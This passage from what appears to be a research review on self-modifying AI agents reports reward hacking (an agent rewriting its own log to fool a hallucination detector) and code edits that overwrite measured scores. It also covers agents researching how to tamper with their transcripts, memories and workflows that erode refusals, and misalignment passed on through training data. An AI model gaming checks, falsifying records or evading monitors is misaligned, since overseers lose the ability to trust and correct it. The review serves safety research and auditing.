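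All three AIDE² versions also come from a single lineage. Testing them on more kernels would give a better estimate of their performance, but would not show what another run would produce. Weco built the system, ran the study and compared the results with its own product, so an independent replication would be more informative than a larger test by the company.

The cause of the decline is unclear too. An agent that finds fewer speed-ups has fewer chances to produce misleading ones, so the rate could fall without the agent becoming more careful. Whenever the model writes code in the final version, it also receives a reminder that private data will decide its score and that it should prefer robust solutions. That reminder alone might reduce reward hacking, in which case the agent might behave differently where it had no reason to expect a hidden test. Srikanth and colleagues say their results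 don't identify which rewrites produced the change.

### Does hiding the grader explain the difference?

Both studies hid part of the grading, so hiding alone cannot explain why their results differ. They hid different parts, and their graders used different evidence.

| | Darwin Gödel Machine, hallucination run | AIDE² |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden from the agent under test | The detector's code | The private test data |
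| Evidence used for the score | A log written by the agent's own code | Submitted solutions run on private data |
| Tasks for each version | Three coding tasks | Several tasks in three fields |
| Effect of a high score | More chances to become a parent | Replaces the current best version |
| Model that wrote the changes | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4.7 |

Agent 114's trick probably depended most on where the evidence came from. If an outside program had recorded the tool calls, rewriting the agent's log would not have removed the markers. AIDE²'s research agent had no such log to alter, because it was graded on how its solutions performed on data it had never seen. But AIDE² also used a much newer model for its outer agent and covered a wider range of tasks, so a trick that worked on only one task would be less valuable.

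The studies also measured different behaviour. Zhang and colleagues found one version that had corrupted the score used to select it, while Srikanth and colleagues measured how often agents exploited a visible score on tasks not used for selection. A low rate on those tasks would not rule out an attack on the private grade. Outside researchers have since audited published runs of self-rewriting agents for harmful changes of this sort.

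An experiment could separate these explanations by starting every run with the same agent, models, tasks and budget. Half the runs would select versions by their public score and half by a private one. Within each half, the agent could edit the logs and scoring scripts in some runs, while in the others they would be out of its reach. Researchers would then count hacks using a third set of tests that no run had used for selection.

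This would take a lot of computing time. Suppose half the runs produced a hack when selection used the public score, and a fifth did when it used the private score. Researchers would need about 40 runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. At eight days each, those 80 runs would take 640 days of running time, though many could run at once.

Weco could run a smaller test on versions it has already created, using KernelBench to compare the accepted versions with the rewrites that won on the public score but lost on the private one. More reward hacking among the rejected rewrites would suggest that the private score had screened it out. Removing the reminder about private data from the final version would separately test the reminder's effect on reward hacking.

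### HyperAgents: changing the improvement procedure

The Darwin Gödel Machine used a fixed, hand-written procedure to turn test results into instructions for the next change. In HyperAgents, Zhang and colleagues replaced this procedure with a meta agent, which can modify both itself and the task agent that does the work. The meta agent receives the code, earlier results, the number of iterations left and an instruction to modify any part of the code.

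Zhang and colleagues tested whether the system had become better at making improvements. They first ran it on two kinds of task, predicting whether a conference would accept a paper and designing rewards for a simulated robot. They then moved the evolved agents to an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. This time they kept the meta agent fixed and gave it 50 iterations to produce a better grader.

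| Parts carried over from the earlier tasks | Median gain in grading accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Task agent only | 0.10 |
| Meta agent only | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63 |

Almost all the benefit came from the meta agent, so the system had learned a procedure that was useful beyond its original tasks. For example, it had written code to track scores across versions and show whether recent versions were improving. But the starting grader scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the gain may have come from fixing the format.

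Zhang and colleagues also tested whether such gains build on each other. After 200 iterations on mathematics grading, runs that began with the evolved agents reached 0.64, compared with 0.61 for runs that began from scratch. The difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

The system's notes on paper review show that behaviour can change a lot while accuracy barely changes. Version 55 predicted 63% of decisions correctly and accepted 25% of papers. Version 64 predicted 61% correctly but accepted 53% of papers, about twice as many. Version 66 then accepted 94%, and its accuracy fell to 52%.

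Even version 66 could still become a parent. In the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents gave each version a weight that depended on

s = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − m))),

where α is the version's score and m is the average of the three highest scores. If paper-review accuracy were the only score and m were 0.62, version 55 would get 0.52 and version 66 would get 0.27. The worse version would therefore be about half as likely to become a parent, before an adjustment that favours versions with fewer working children.

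An outside test that began from a stronger starting point found smaller gains. Wang and colleagues ran HyperAgents with GPT-5.4 on two benchmarks, using two existing harnesses. Average success rose in all four combinations of harness and benchmark, by between 1.8 and 6.6 percentage points. But on the 89 coding tasks, the number that the agent solved at least once in eight attempts fell by one with one harness and by three with the other, though changes that small could be due to chance.

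Wang and colleagues also modified agents from four groups to see which starting points led to the best improvements. The highest-scoring agent did not produce the largest average gain in any group. This suggests that an archive can find improvements that AIDE²'s rule of always rewriting the best version would miss. But an archive can also keep a version like agent 114 available as a parent until someone identifies the problem. Ren and colleagues describe another approach from the 1990s, Schmidhuber's success-story algorithm, which undid self-modifications by backtracking.

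### Short runs with fixed models

None of these experiments retrained a language model, so they cannot show how a model's learned tendencies might drift as it trains itself. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future Darwin Gödel Machine could rewrite its own training script, but they did not try this because training a model takes so much computing power.

Zhang and colleagues could trace agent 114's perfect score to a few lines of code because they had a record of every edit and knew how the detector worked. An owner who didn't know that the markers mattered might have kept agent 114 as the best version.

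The main runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE² lasted only about two weeks and eight days, respectively. Zhang and colleagues watched their systems throughout and reported no harmful or malicious behaviour in the main Darwin Gödel Machine experiments. A few short runs cannot rule out uncommon failures. Even three AIDE² runs without a serious failure would be statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to 63% per run. They would be even weaker evidence of how a system would behave if left unsupervised for a year.

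Zhang and colleagues kept the Darwin Gödel Machine's outer program fixed because their computing budget was limited, and they say evolving it too could require exponentially more computing. A developer with far more computing power could let a system rewrite its own rules for selecting versions, but these experiments give little indication of how it would change them.

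## Experiments on agents that change their weights, memory, tools and workflow

Developers train chatbots and agents to refuse harmful requests, such as writing a virus. A self-modifying agent could stop refusing them as it gets better at its work, because the score used to select its changes usually measures only the work. Shao and colleagues looked for this problem in existing self-improving systems that change their weights, memory, tools or workflow. They found unsafe behaviour with all four kinds of change, though it arose in different ways and at different speeds.

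### Weights: a gradual decline

Absolute Zero is a training method in which one language model writes coding problems and then solves them. The model earns rewards for writing problems it can learn from and for solving them correctly, and a computer checks the solutions by running the code. The training does not reward the model for refusing harmful requests.

Shao and colleagues compared published models from before and after this self-training and found that safety scores were lower afterwards. They also trained two models with 7 billion parameters this way for 200 steps, testing them every 10 steps on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests. The share of safe answers gradually fell during training, even though the self-generated data contained nothing openly harmful.

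They suggest that safety training is shallow, so further training easily erodes it. Training on code changes the same weights that produce refusals, and no part of the score rewards preserving those refusals.

Some of the Absolute Zero models started as base models, which have learned to predict text but have had little safety training, so their decline is weak evidence of how well careful safety training would hold up. AgentGen, which trains an agent on planning tasks that a language model generates, provides stronger evidence. It started from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, a model with safety training, and its score also fell on a test with 2,000 cases. SEAgent learned to operate a computer by practising on increasingly difficult tasks. Before self-training, it refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites, but afterwards it carried out the instructions and clicked on the sites.

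### Memory: the same weights, fewer refusals

An agent can also become less safe without any training. SE-Agent is a coding agent that writes down lessons from its past attempts and reads them before new tasks. Shao and colleagues ran it with the model Qwen3-Coder-480B for three rounds on 50 ordinary software problems, then gave it 160 requests for malicious code. It refused 159 of them (99.4%) without the lessons and 87 (54.4%) with them. The share of requests for which it produced the harmful result rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

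The comparison does not show whether the lessons caused the change, since any long text might distract a model from its safety instructions. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. Their agents gathered experience only from harmless tasks, on websites or in a simulated household, and then received harmful ones. In a control condition, the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. The table gives the percentage of harmful tasks that the agents carried out.

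| Model and setting | No memories | With memories | Same length, without memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, websites | 37.0 | 51.0 | 38.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, websites | 17.0 | 22.0 | 17.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, household | 24.5 | 32.3 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, household | 15.6 | 24.5 | 16.0 |

Longer instructions had little effect, so most of the rise came from the content of the memories. In a related test with a fixed set of memories, harmful behaviour increased in all seven models on all three benchmarks.

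Zhao and colleagues then read cases in which a memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most of these memories described how to complete a task, such as opening a container and placing an object inside. A memory store built from completed tasks contains many examples of acting and none of declining. Retrieving more memories at a time made the agents less safe, although each memory was harmless.

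In a minority of cases, including 39% of those examined for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the household setting, the agent mainly learned the correct output format from the memory. These agents may have become better at completing tasks without becoming less cautious. A rise in completed harmful tasks can therefore overstate the loss of caution.

An agent's harmless experience seems much less dangerous when later requests are harmless too. In *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), agents worked on a mix of malicious and harmless tasks and saved procedures, called skills, as they went. The researchers then cleared everything except the skills and gave the agents three harmless tasks. In one example, a user asks the agent to install a script that sends private configuration files to an outside address, and to save it as the team's standard. Much later, someone asks for the standard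 scripts on a new computer, and the agent installs the same script again.

Mao and colleagues tested 21 combinations of agent and learning method. All 21 saved unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them in a new session, and 15 then caused harm. When the researchers used harmless tasks instead of malicious ones, the average rate of harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%.

These results are compatible with those of Zhao and colleagues, who gave their agents harmful requests at the end. Harmless experience can make an agent more willing to carry out a harmful request without making it do much harm on ordinary work. An unsupervised agent that takes requests from strangers would be exposed to both problems.

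### Why memory can change behaviour suddenly

Shao and colleagues also simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds, storing its experiences and customers' ratings in memory. Every ten rounds they tested it with ten queries. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. It then treated refunds as a way to earn high ratings.

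This is a single simulation with only ten test queries, so each answer moves the result by ten percentage points. It shows that one rewarded mistake can change an agent's behaviour, but not how often that happens.

In a wider test, the researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a ready-made history of actions and ratings. In one, earlier patients had responded well to reassurance, so the agent told a patient with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. The seven models chose unsafe actions in 71.8% of cases on average, but in none when they had no memories. Because the researchers wrote the misleading histories, the test measures how models respond to bad lessons rather than how often agents learn them.

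The difference in speed may be because training usually changes weights in small steps, so a habit has to build up over many examples, whereas a new memory can affect the next task that retrieves it. In online memory tests by Zhao and colleagues, harmful behaviour also rose early, then levelled off without falling back, and it worsened further in runs of more than 800 steps.

Mao and colleagues found that the first three malicious tasks caused most of the increase in harm. In two combinations they examined closely, harm in the new session rose from 16.0% with no malicious tasks to 35.3% after three and 41.3% after nine. The 16.0% figure is hard to reconcile with the average of 1.5% after harmless experience, unless these two combinations produced almost all of the harm behind that average.

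Slow and sudden changes need different checks. Suppose a model's share of safe answers falls by half a percentage point every ten steps. On a test of 400 requests, that is a drop of two answers, which could easily be due to chance. A gate that compared each version only with its parent might accept every step, even though the model would give 40 fewer safe answers than the original after 200 steps. Comparing each version with the original would reveal the decline.

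A daily comparison with the original would also reveal the refund habit, but only after the agent had given away a day's refunds. An owner could catch it sooner by checking each new memory before the agent uses it. A bad memory is also easier to remove than a habit stored in the weights.

### Tools: code that outlives its purpose

An agent that saves a program it has written may later reuse it where doing so is unsafe. Shao and colleagues built 25 test cases, each with a different type of security flaw. In one, the agent unpacks an ordinary archive and may save a tool for doing so. It then has to unpack a second archive, which could contain a file path designed to overwrite a system file. If the saved tool doesn't check paths, reusing it on the second archive could overwrite that file, even though the tool worked safely on the first.

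On average across eight models, 65.5% of these cases ended unsafely. The saved tool was flawed in 34.5% of cases, and in 31% the tool was sound but the agent used it without a necessary check. In a separate example, an agent made a tool to remove names and phone numbers from customer records, then used it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postcodes, which can be enough to identify a patient.

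With 25 cases, the estimates for individual models are rough. A model that failed 17 cases, or 68%, could have a true failure rate anywhere from about 48% to 83%. The 65.5% figure also doesn't measure how much reusing code increases failures. An agent that wrote new code for every task might make many of the same mistakes, though it would have a new chance to avoid them each time.

Agents can also adopt tools from outside. The researchers hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, producing 371 samples, and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The most cautious of six models refused only 7.3% of the samples.

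### Workflow: choosing the most complete answer

A workflow sets how many times an agent calls a model and what it does with the answers. Shao and colleagues used the AFlow system to improve a coding workflow over 20 rounds. The workflow began as a single call to the model. The best version made three independent attempts, then used another call to combine them or choose one. The refusal rate for malicious coding requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the attack success rate rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

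Nothing in the new workflow looks dangerous, and the model's weights were unchanged. But the final step tended to favour detailed answers. In one case, it selected code that communicated with an attacker's server instead of code that only printed a message to simulate doing so.

A simple calculation shows that a workflow can lose most of its refusals without any change in the model. If the model refuses 36.3% of the time on each of three independent attempts, and the final step picks any answer that isn't a refusal, the workflow refuses only when all three attempts are refusals. This happens 0.363³, or 4.8%, of the time. The result is close to the measured 5.6%, but the match may be partly a coincidence, because three attempts at the same request are unlikely to be fully independent.

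### How far the remedies restored safety

Shao and colleagues tested a simple remedy for every route except the creation of new tools, for which they only proposed security scans. They gave the model that had trained itself a short round of safety training. They told agents with memories to treat those memories as references and decide independently. For the workflow, they added an instruction to the final step to pay attention to safety.

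| What they measured | Before the change | After the change | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights: safe answers | Above 62.75% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory: harmful coding requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory: unsafe actions in the 40 written cases | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Workflow: harmful coding requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The instructions for memory and workflow each recovered only about a quarter of the loss. A direct warning about outside tools worked better. When the researchers told the agent to assess a project's safety first, refusals rose from 7.3% to 69% for one model and from 2.7% to 68.5% for another. But an agent that still adopted nearly a third of the malicious projects it came across would soon have one among its tools.

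Stronger remedies can make an agent less useful. Zhao and colleagues added examples of refusals to their agents' memories, which limited the rise in harmful behaviour but also made the agents refuse harmless tasks. Mao and colleagues' SafeEvolve removes unsafe passages from skills when the agent saves them and ranks risky skills lower when the agent retrieves them. It cut harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4%, but also lowered task completion from 53.3% to 40.7%. A version designed to preserve useful steps completed 52% of tasks, with harm at 5.3%.

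SecureClaw, an existing security tool for the same agent, had a harm rate of 4.7%, nearly as low as SafeEvolve's, and completed 60% of tasks. Each rate covers 150 test tasks, so the two harm rates reflect a difference of one task. However, agents using SafeEvolve retrieved an unsafe skill in 8.7% of tasks, compared with 24.7% for SecureClaw.

Most of these tests measured the agent soon after the remedy, but an unsupervised system would keep changing. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 683 papers and found little evidence on whether repairs fix everything derived from a bad change, or whether they last once the agent starts adapting again. For example, deleting the refund memory might not remove a rule the agent had already written because of it.

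### Do the results hold for newer models?

The original study used models from 2025 or earlier, and other models judged most of the answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the test of saved tools and was also one of the models tested. People also checked the 40 written cases, but the tests were small and handmade, so they give only a rough idea of how often agents fail. The study by Zhao and colleagues is the closest to an independent replication of the memory results, though it also used mostly 2025 models. Another follow-up, *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), focuses on how attackers could exploit self-modification.

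Newer models have not eliminated the problem. Mao and colleagues ran all their agents on MiniMax-M2.7, a 2026 model, and had three people label 450 of the recorded runs. A second model judge's labels matched the human majority 93.6% of the time, about as often as the people agreed with one another.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna as personal assistants with access to a fictional person's emails, finances and health records. Ordinary requests encouraged the agents to be quicker or more thorough, and the agents could save changes to their instructions, memory or tools. One agent wrote a tool that removed private details only on request, not by default. The researchers then stopped further changes and tested the agents on new tasks.

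In the main results, the self-modifying agents failed 43.9% of the safety tests and the unmodified agents failed none. The zero reflects how the researchers chose the tests, since they had searched for ones on which the unmodified agent was safe and the modified one was not. Across all 3,435 candidate tests generated during the search, the modified agents failed 1,105 (32%) and the unmodified agents failed 833 (24%). On 242 candidates, only the unmodified agent failed.

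An increase of eight percentage points is a much better guide to the effect than one of 44, though even the smaller figure comes from a search aimed at finding failures. The modified agents also completed more of the selected tasks, 47.2% compared with 35.7%. Kimi K2.5 judged all the results, including its own.

Das and colleagues also tested a monitor that reads the agent's written reasoning before the agent acts. For Kimi K2.5, the monitor caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the harm from changes to instructions or memory, but only 55% from changes to tools, because an agent can reason harmlessly and then run a flawed tool.

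These three follow-up studies support the findings on memory and saved tools. None of them retrained a model, so they do not test whether a 2026 model would also gradually lose its safety training as it trained itself.

### The Goal Drift Index

Refusal tests cover only one kind of change, so researchers have looked for a more general measure. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, propose a Goal Drift Index, which compares a model's outputs across repeated rounds of improvement. It combines four measures, with these weights:

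- 0.38 for changes in meaning
- 0.29 for changes in the statistical distribution of outputs
- 0.21 for changes in structure and format
- 0.12 for changes in vocabulary

The researchers had people label examples of drift, then used logistic regression to find the weights that best predicted those labels. They also set a warning threshold of 0.44.

One experiment tested Qwen3-8B on 189 tasks in coding, mathematics and truthful question-answering, with up to 20 rounds of improvement per task. Quality rose by 18.3% in coding and 16.8% in mathematics, but by only 3.8% in truthfulness. The average index was between 0.32 and 0.35 in all three areas. The model broke no rules in coding or mathematics, but broke them 170 times in the truthfulness tasks, most often by making things up.

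The low index is less reassuring than it looks, because the researchers stopped a run whenever the index passed its threshold. *SAHOO* also gives conflicting figures for the share of tasks that converged (27.5% and 91.5%) and for the size of the calibration set (six tasks and 18).

More importantly, the index measures behaviour rather than objectives. If the warehouse program began to neglect small customers but kept writing its schedules in the same way, the index might barely change. It could rise if the program kept the same objective but explained its schedules more clearly. A reviewer could use a high reading to decide where to look, but cannot conclude from a low one that the objective is unchanged.

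### Traits hidden in training data

A check on outputs can also miss what a model passes on through its training data. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's traits from data that seems to have nothing to do with them. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, recount and repeat the basic experiment:

1. The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats.
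2. The teacher continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. A filter removes anything except numbers and separators.
4. A "student" that started from the same model trains on the numbers.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal, and it says "cat" more often than before.

The teacher's preference seems to slightly alter which digits it chooses. A student that starts from the same weights can sometimes reproduce this pattern by acquiring the same preference. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports that the method can also pass on misaligned and unsafe behaviour. Transfer is much weaker between different models, and according to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), it does not occur when the teacher and student come from different starting models.

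A system that trains on its own output meets this condition because teacher and student belong to the same lineage. This could make a bad change harder to undo. If an owner finds a harmful habit in version 40, goes back to version 30, and retrains it on data that version 40 produced, the habit might return even if the data looks clean.

Filtering the data may not stop a teacher model from passing its traits to a student. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found that a teacher's preference for dolphins passed to a student through paraphrases of ordinary text. The student's preference rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins, and by 18.1 when it contradicted the preference. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment can pass to the student even when the teacher only scores the student's text. *Beyond Owls* (2026)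 extended the effect to learned skills and to backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off.

Nief and colleagues give reasons to doubt that the effect is robust. When they trained with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones, the effect was strongest with a moderate number of added weights and weaker with fewer or more. It disappeared when they trained all the model's weights.

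The effect also depended on the instructions at the start of a conversation. One model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when given the same opening instructions as in training, but in only 12.9% when given none. Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 using OpenAI's training service, but OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains models, so their results don't show whether the effect depends on LoRA.

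The danger to a self-training system depends partly on how it trains. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a teacher model's preference can appear in the student model as a different, related preference, so a test for the original trait might find nothing. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) proposes looking for unknown traits by comparing how a student's weights change when it trains on different datasets. It is still unknown whether traits survive the many rounds of training in a long lineage of models.

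## Audits: how well can harmful changes be found afterwards?

Practical gates let some harmful changes through, so an owner may have to look for them later. If an auditor traces a fault to version 30, the owner can go back to version 29 and discard the later versions. The auditor may be a person or another AI model, and both depend on records that the system itself may have written.

### Records that the system may be able to edit

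When a system changes its code, an auditor can compare the two versions and get a diff, a list of the lines that differ. The diff shows what changed but not what the change was for. Agent 114's new log format, for example, would look harmless to anyone who didn't know about the detector.

A record of each version's parent helps an auditor work out when a bad line of code appeared and which versions inherited it. If the program keeps this record itself and names the wrong parent, the auditor could repair one branch while the fault remains in another.

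Logs show what the agent did, but the agent's own code often writes them. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that OpenAI agents involved in an attack on the company Hugging Face in July 2026 researched how to tamper with their own transcripts.

Stored test results can mislead even when the tests are sound. Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, describe a mostly harmless change containing two lines that replace the measured accuracy with a perfect 1.0 just before the program saves it. Rerunning the tests would expose the edit if the auditor used a copy of the test code that the system could not change.

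An owner can make all these records more trustworthy by having a separate program write them to storage that the system can't reach. The auditor would then know what had changed, but would still have to recognise which changes were harmful.

### Classifying harness tampering

Wang and colleagues sort cases of harness tampering by the operation that goes wrong and the obligation it breaks. They divide operations into five functional roles:

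- Execution: setting up, loading or running a version
- Evaluation: turning the outputs of a run into scores or judgements
- Selection: deciding which versions to keep, reject or build on
- Recording: creating or updating records of versions, results and decisions
- Propagation: supplying versions, records or memory to later iterations

The table gives their seven obligations, with examples from the warehouse.

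| Obligation | What must hold | How the warehouse program could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement validity | A measurement supports the conclusion people draw from it | It counts printed labels as dispatched parcels |
| Representational fidelity | A record matches what happened | It measures 82% on time and saves 100% |
| Procedural integrity | A calculation or decision follows the required procedure | It keeps a version after one good day when the rule requires five |
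| Authorization and access boundaries | The system uses only what it has permission to use | It reads the orders for the test week in advance |
| Protected artifact and state integrity | Protected files keep their required contents | It changes the promised delivery dates |
| Provenance and source attribution | Each item carries the right version, run and source | It files version 12's score under version 13 |
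| Required-set completeness | Nothing required is missing | It leaves the two worst days out of the average |

The edit that saved an accuracy of 1.0 breaks representational fidelity during recording.

These labels depend only on what changed in the code, so an auditor doesn't have to guess what the model intended or show that the new version benefited. But this also means that an ordinary bug that files a score under the wrong version counts as tampering, so a high rate of tampering doesn't necessarily mean a high rate of cheating.

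### Tests with planted edits

Real changes don't come labeled as harmful or harmless, so Wang and colleagues tested auditors by planting edits whose status they already knew.

1. They took recorded changes from HyperAgents, the Darwin Gödel Machine and AFlow, the system that improves workflows.
2. For each change, GPT 5.6 Sol wrote between one and five pairs of edits. Both edits in a pair belonged in the same place and seemed to do the same job, but only one broke an obligation.
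3. The researchers inserted these edits into the recorded change.
4. The auditor received the whole change, along with the earlier version of every file it touched.

In the warehouse, one edit might round the on-time share to the nearest percentage point before saving it, while the other edit in the pair always rounds it up to 100%. Because the same model wrote both, an auditor can't tell them apart by their style. People also checked the quality of some of the pairs.

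In the classification test, the auditor judged whether specified lines were tampering. The localisation test was harder because the auditor had to find the lines itself. Recall is the share of planted tampering that the auditor found, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless planted edits that it wrongly flagged. The table shows seven of the ten auditors.

| Auditor | Classification accuracy | Localisation recall | False-positive rate |
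|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 84.2% | 9.4% |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 89.6% | 74.9% | 6.3% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 87.6% | 86.7% | 9.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 83.6% | 59.8% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 56.0% | 24.8% | 0.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 53.7% | 48.2% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained for the task | 53.5% | 83.4% | 81.2% |

The best classification score was 90.4%, compared with 49.6% for random guessing. Localisation recall varied much more, from 24.8% to 86.7% among the eight models given only instructions. Training the small Qwen model on similar examples raised its recall to 83.4%, but it then also flagged most of the harmless edits. A simple classifier based on the words in the code reached only 56.2% accuracy, which suggests that wording alone provides little information.

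Auditors were much worse at naming the type of tampering. In the localisation test, the best scores were 53.3% for the functional role and 61.3% for the obligation, with every missed edit counted as wrong.

GPT 5.6 Sol had the highest recall of these eight models, but it had also written the planted edits, so they may have been easier for it to find because they matched its own idea of a violation. Claude Opus 5 had nearly the same recall without having written the edits.

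### The audit of real runs

Wang and colleagues then audited published runs of five systems. The systems included ADAS, which searches for new agent designs written as code, and ScientistOne, an automated research system that edits task files and shared settings but doesn't rewrite its own harness. The team chose GPT 5.6 Luna as the auditor because it was cheap. The localisation test had cost about $8 with Luna and $244 with Sol.

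| System | Iterations with at least one finding | Average findings per iteration |
|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 |

They also traced the ancestors of the best agent at each point in a run. The final best agents carried an average of 5.2 findings in HyperAgents and 3.5 in the Darwin Gödel Machine, compared with 1.0 in ScientistOne and 0.3 in AFlow. In those first two systems, some findings from the first ten iterations remained at the end of runs of 80 to 100 iterations. ADAS's published files didn't contain enough information to reconstruct its lineage.

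The kinds of tampering seemed to differ between systems. In HyperAgents, 59% of findings concerned evaluation, while in the Darwin Gödel Machine, 30% concerned recording. But these percentages are rough, because Luna assigned the wrong role to nearly half of the planted tampering it located.

### How many of the findings are real?

Luna wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless planted edits. If it wrongly flagged ordinary edits at the same rate, and its errors were independent, the probability of at least one false finding in ten harmless edits would be 1 − 0.937¹⁰, or 48%. False alarms alone could then account for all the Darwin Gödel Machine findings if each iteration contained about 19 harmless edits, and for all the HyperAgents findings if each contained about 15.

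The real false-alarm rate may be lower, because the harmless planted edits closely resembled tampering. An auditor should find it easier to clear an ordinary edit, such as one that renames a variable or corrects a file path. If Luna flagged only 1% of ordinary edits, a set of ten would produce at least one false finding less than 10% of the time. The tests with planted edits can't measure the rate for ordinary edits, because the ordinary edits around the planted ones had no verified labels.

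Wang and colleagues also inspected a sample of Luna's predictions by hand to assess whether its performance on planted edits carried over to natural ones. The details of this check are in a supplement, and the rates in the paper itself include every finding Luna made.

The study is good evidence that tampering occurs in self-improving systems, because the researchers manually found examples in recorded runs that met their definition of tampering. They used these examples to guide the model that wrote the planted edits. But the figures of 63.1% and 73.6% measure how often Luna flagged tampering, which could be well above or below the true rate. Luna also missed a quarter of the planted cases.

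The survival of early findings needs similar caution, because a harmless edit that Luna wrongly flagged could also remain in the code for 80 iterations. If a final agent had inherited 100 harmless edits, a false-positive rate of 6.3% would produce about six false findings, more than the average in HyperAgents.

Researchers could test an audit's findings by undoing each flagged edit in a final agent, then scoring the agent with both its own test harness and independent test code. If only the harness's score fell, the edit had been inflating it. This would not detect some kinds of tampering, such as omitting a record, but it would show which flagged edits had affected the results.

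### When tampering is rare

The planted edits came in pairs, one harmful and one harmless, but harmful edits may be much rarer in a long run. If a system made 10 harmful edits and 1,000 harmless ones, and Luna's error rates were the same as in the tests, Luna would find 7 or 8 of the harmful edits, miss the other 2 or 3, and raise 63 false alarms.

The share of alarms that are real is

pR/(pR + (1 − p)F),

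where p is the share of edits that are harmful, R is recall and F is the false-positive rate. For Luna, this comes to 92% when half the edits are harmful, but only about 11% in the example with 10 harmful edits among 1,010. The owner would have to investigate about 70 alarms to find 7 or 8 harmful edits.

Other auditors would fail in different ways on the same 1,010 edits:

| Auditor | Harmful edits found, out of 10 | False alarms |
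|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2 or 3 | 2 |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 7 or 8 | 63 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 8 or 9 | 93 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained for the task | 8 or 9 | 812 |

An owner could use two auditors and investigate only the edits that both flag. If Luna and Claude Opus 5 made independent errors, both would flag about 6 of the 10 harmful edits and only about 6 harmless ones. In practice, some harmless edits would probably mislead both models, so there would be more false alarms.

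Using an audit to choose between versions could also make the audit less reliable. If the owner discards every version the auditor flags, the surviving versions will include those with harmful edits that the auditor missed. Over many iterations, the search could favour edits that the auditor misses, as happened with Ofria's replication test. The auditor's recall on planted edits might then overstate the share of real harmful edits it would catch.

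### What reading the code cannot show

An auditor who understood every line of a program could still miss a fault in the tools that built it. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) described a compiler that secretly added a back door to the program that checks passwords. The compiler also added this hidden behaviour to any new compiler it built. The source code of both programs could therefore be clean, so reading it wouldn't reveal the back door. Thompson concluded that inspecting source code alone can't establish that a program is trustworthy.

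Wheeler agrees that even a complete analysis of the source code would miss the attack, but *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* describes a way to check a compiler for it. The auditor compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, trusted compiler, uses the result to compile the source code again, and then compares the final program with the suspect compiler.

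In a self-modifying agent, the language model and the current harness together write the next version, so they play the role of the compiler. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) found that such agents can, under some conditions, pass a tendency to write insecure code on to later versions. Wheeler's check is hard to adapt here. Two language models with the same instructions will usually write different code even if both are sound, so a mismatch would not reveal a fault.

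### Why changed weights are harder to read

A programmer can usually work out what a line of code does, but a single weight means nothing on its own. Training can change a huge number of weights at once, and an auditor could list every change without learning whether the warehouse's model had started to put small customers last. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, explains that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

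An auditor can test the model's behaviour instead, but has to think of the right tests. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, point out that a change may appear only in rare situations that nobody anticipated. They propose comparing the model with its earlier version on ordinary text from the web. At each point in a text, a language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of one) a score called a logit. For a token v after a text x, the change is

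Δᵥ(x) = (new model's logit for v) − (old model's logit for v).

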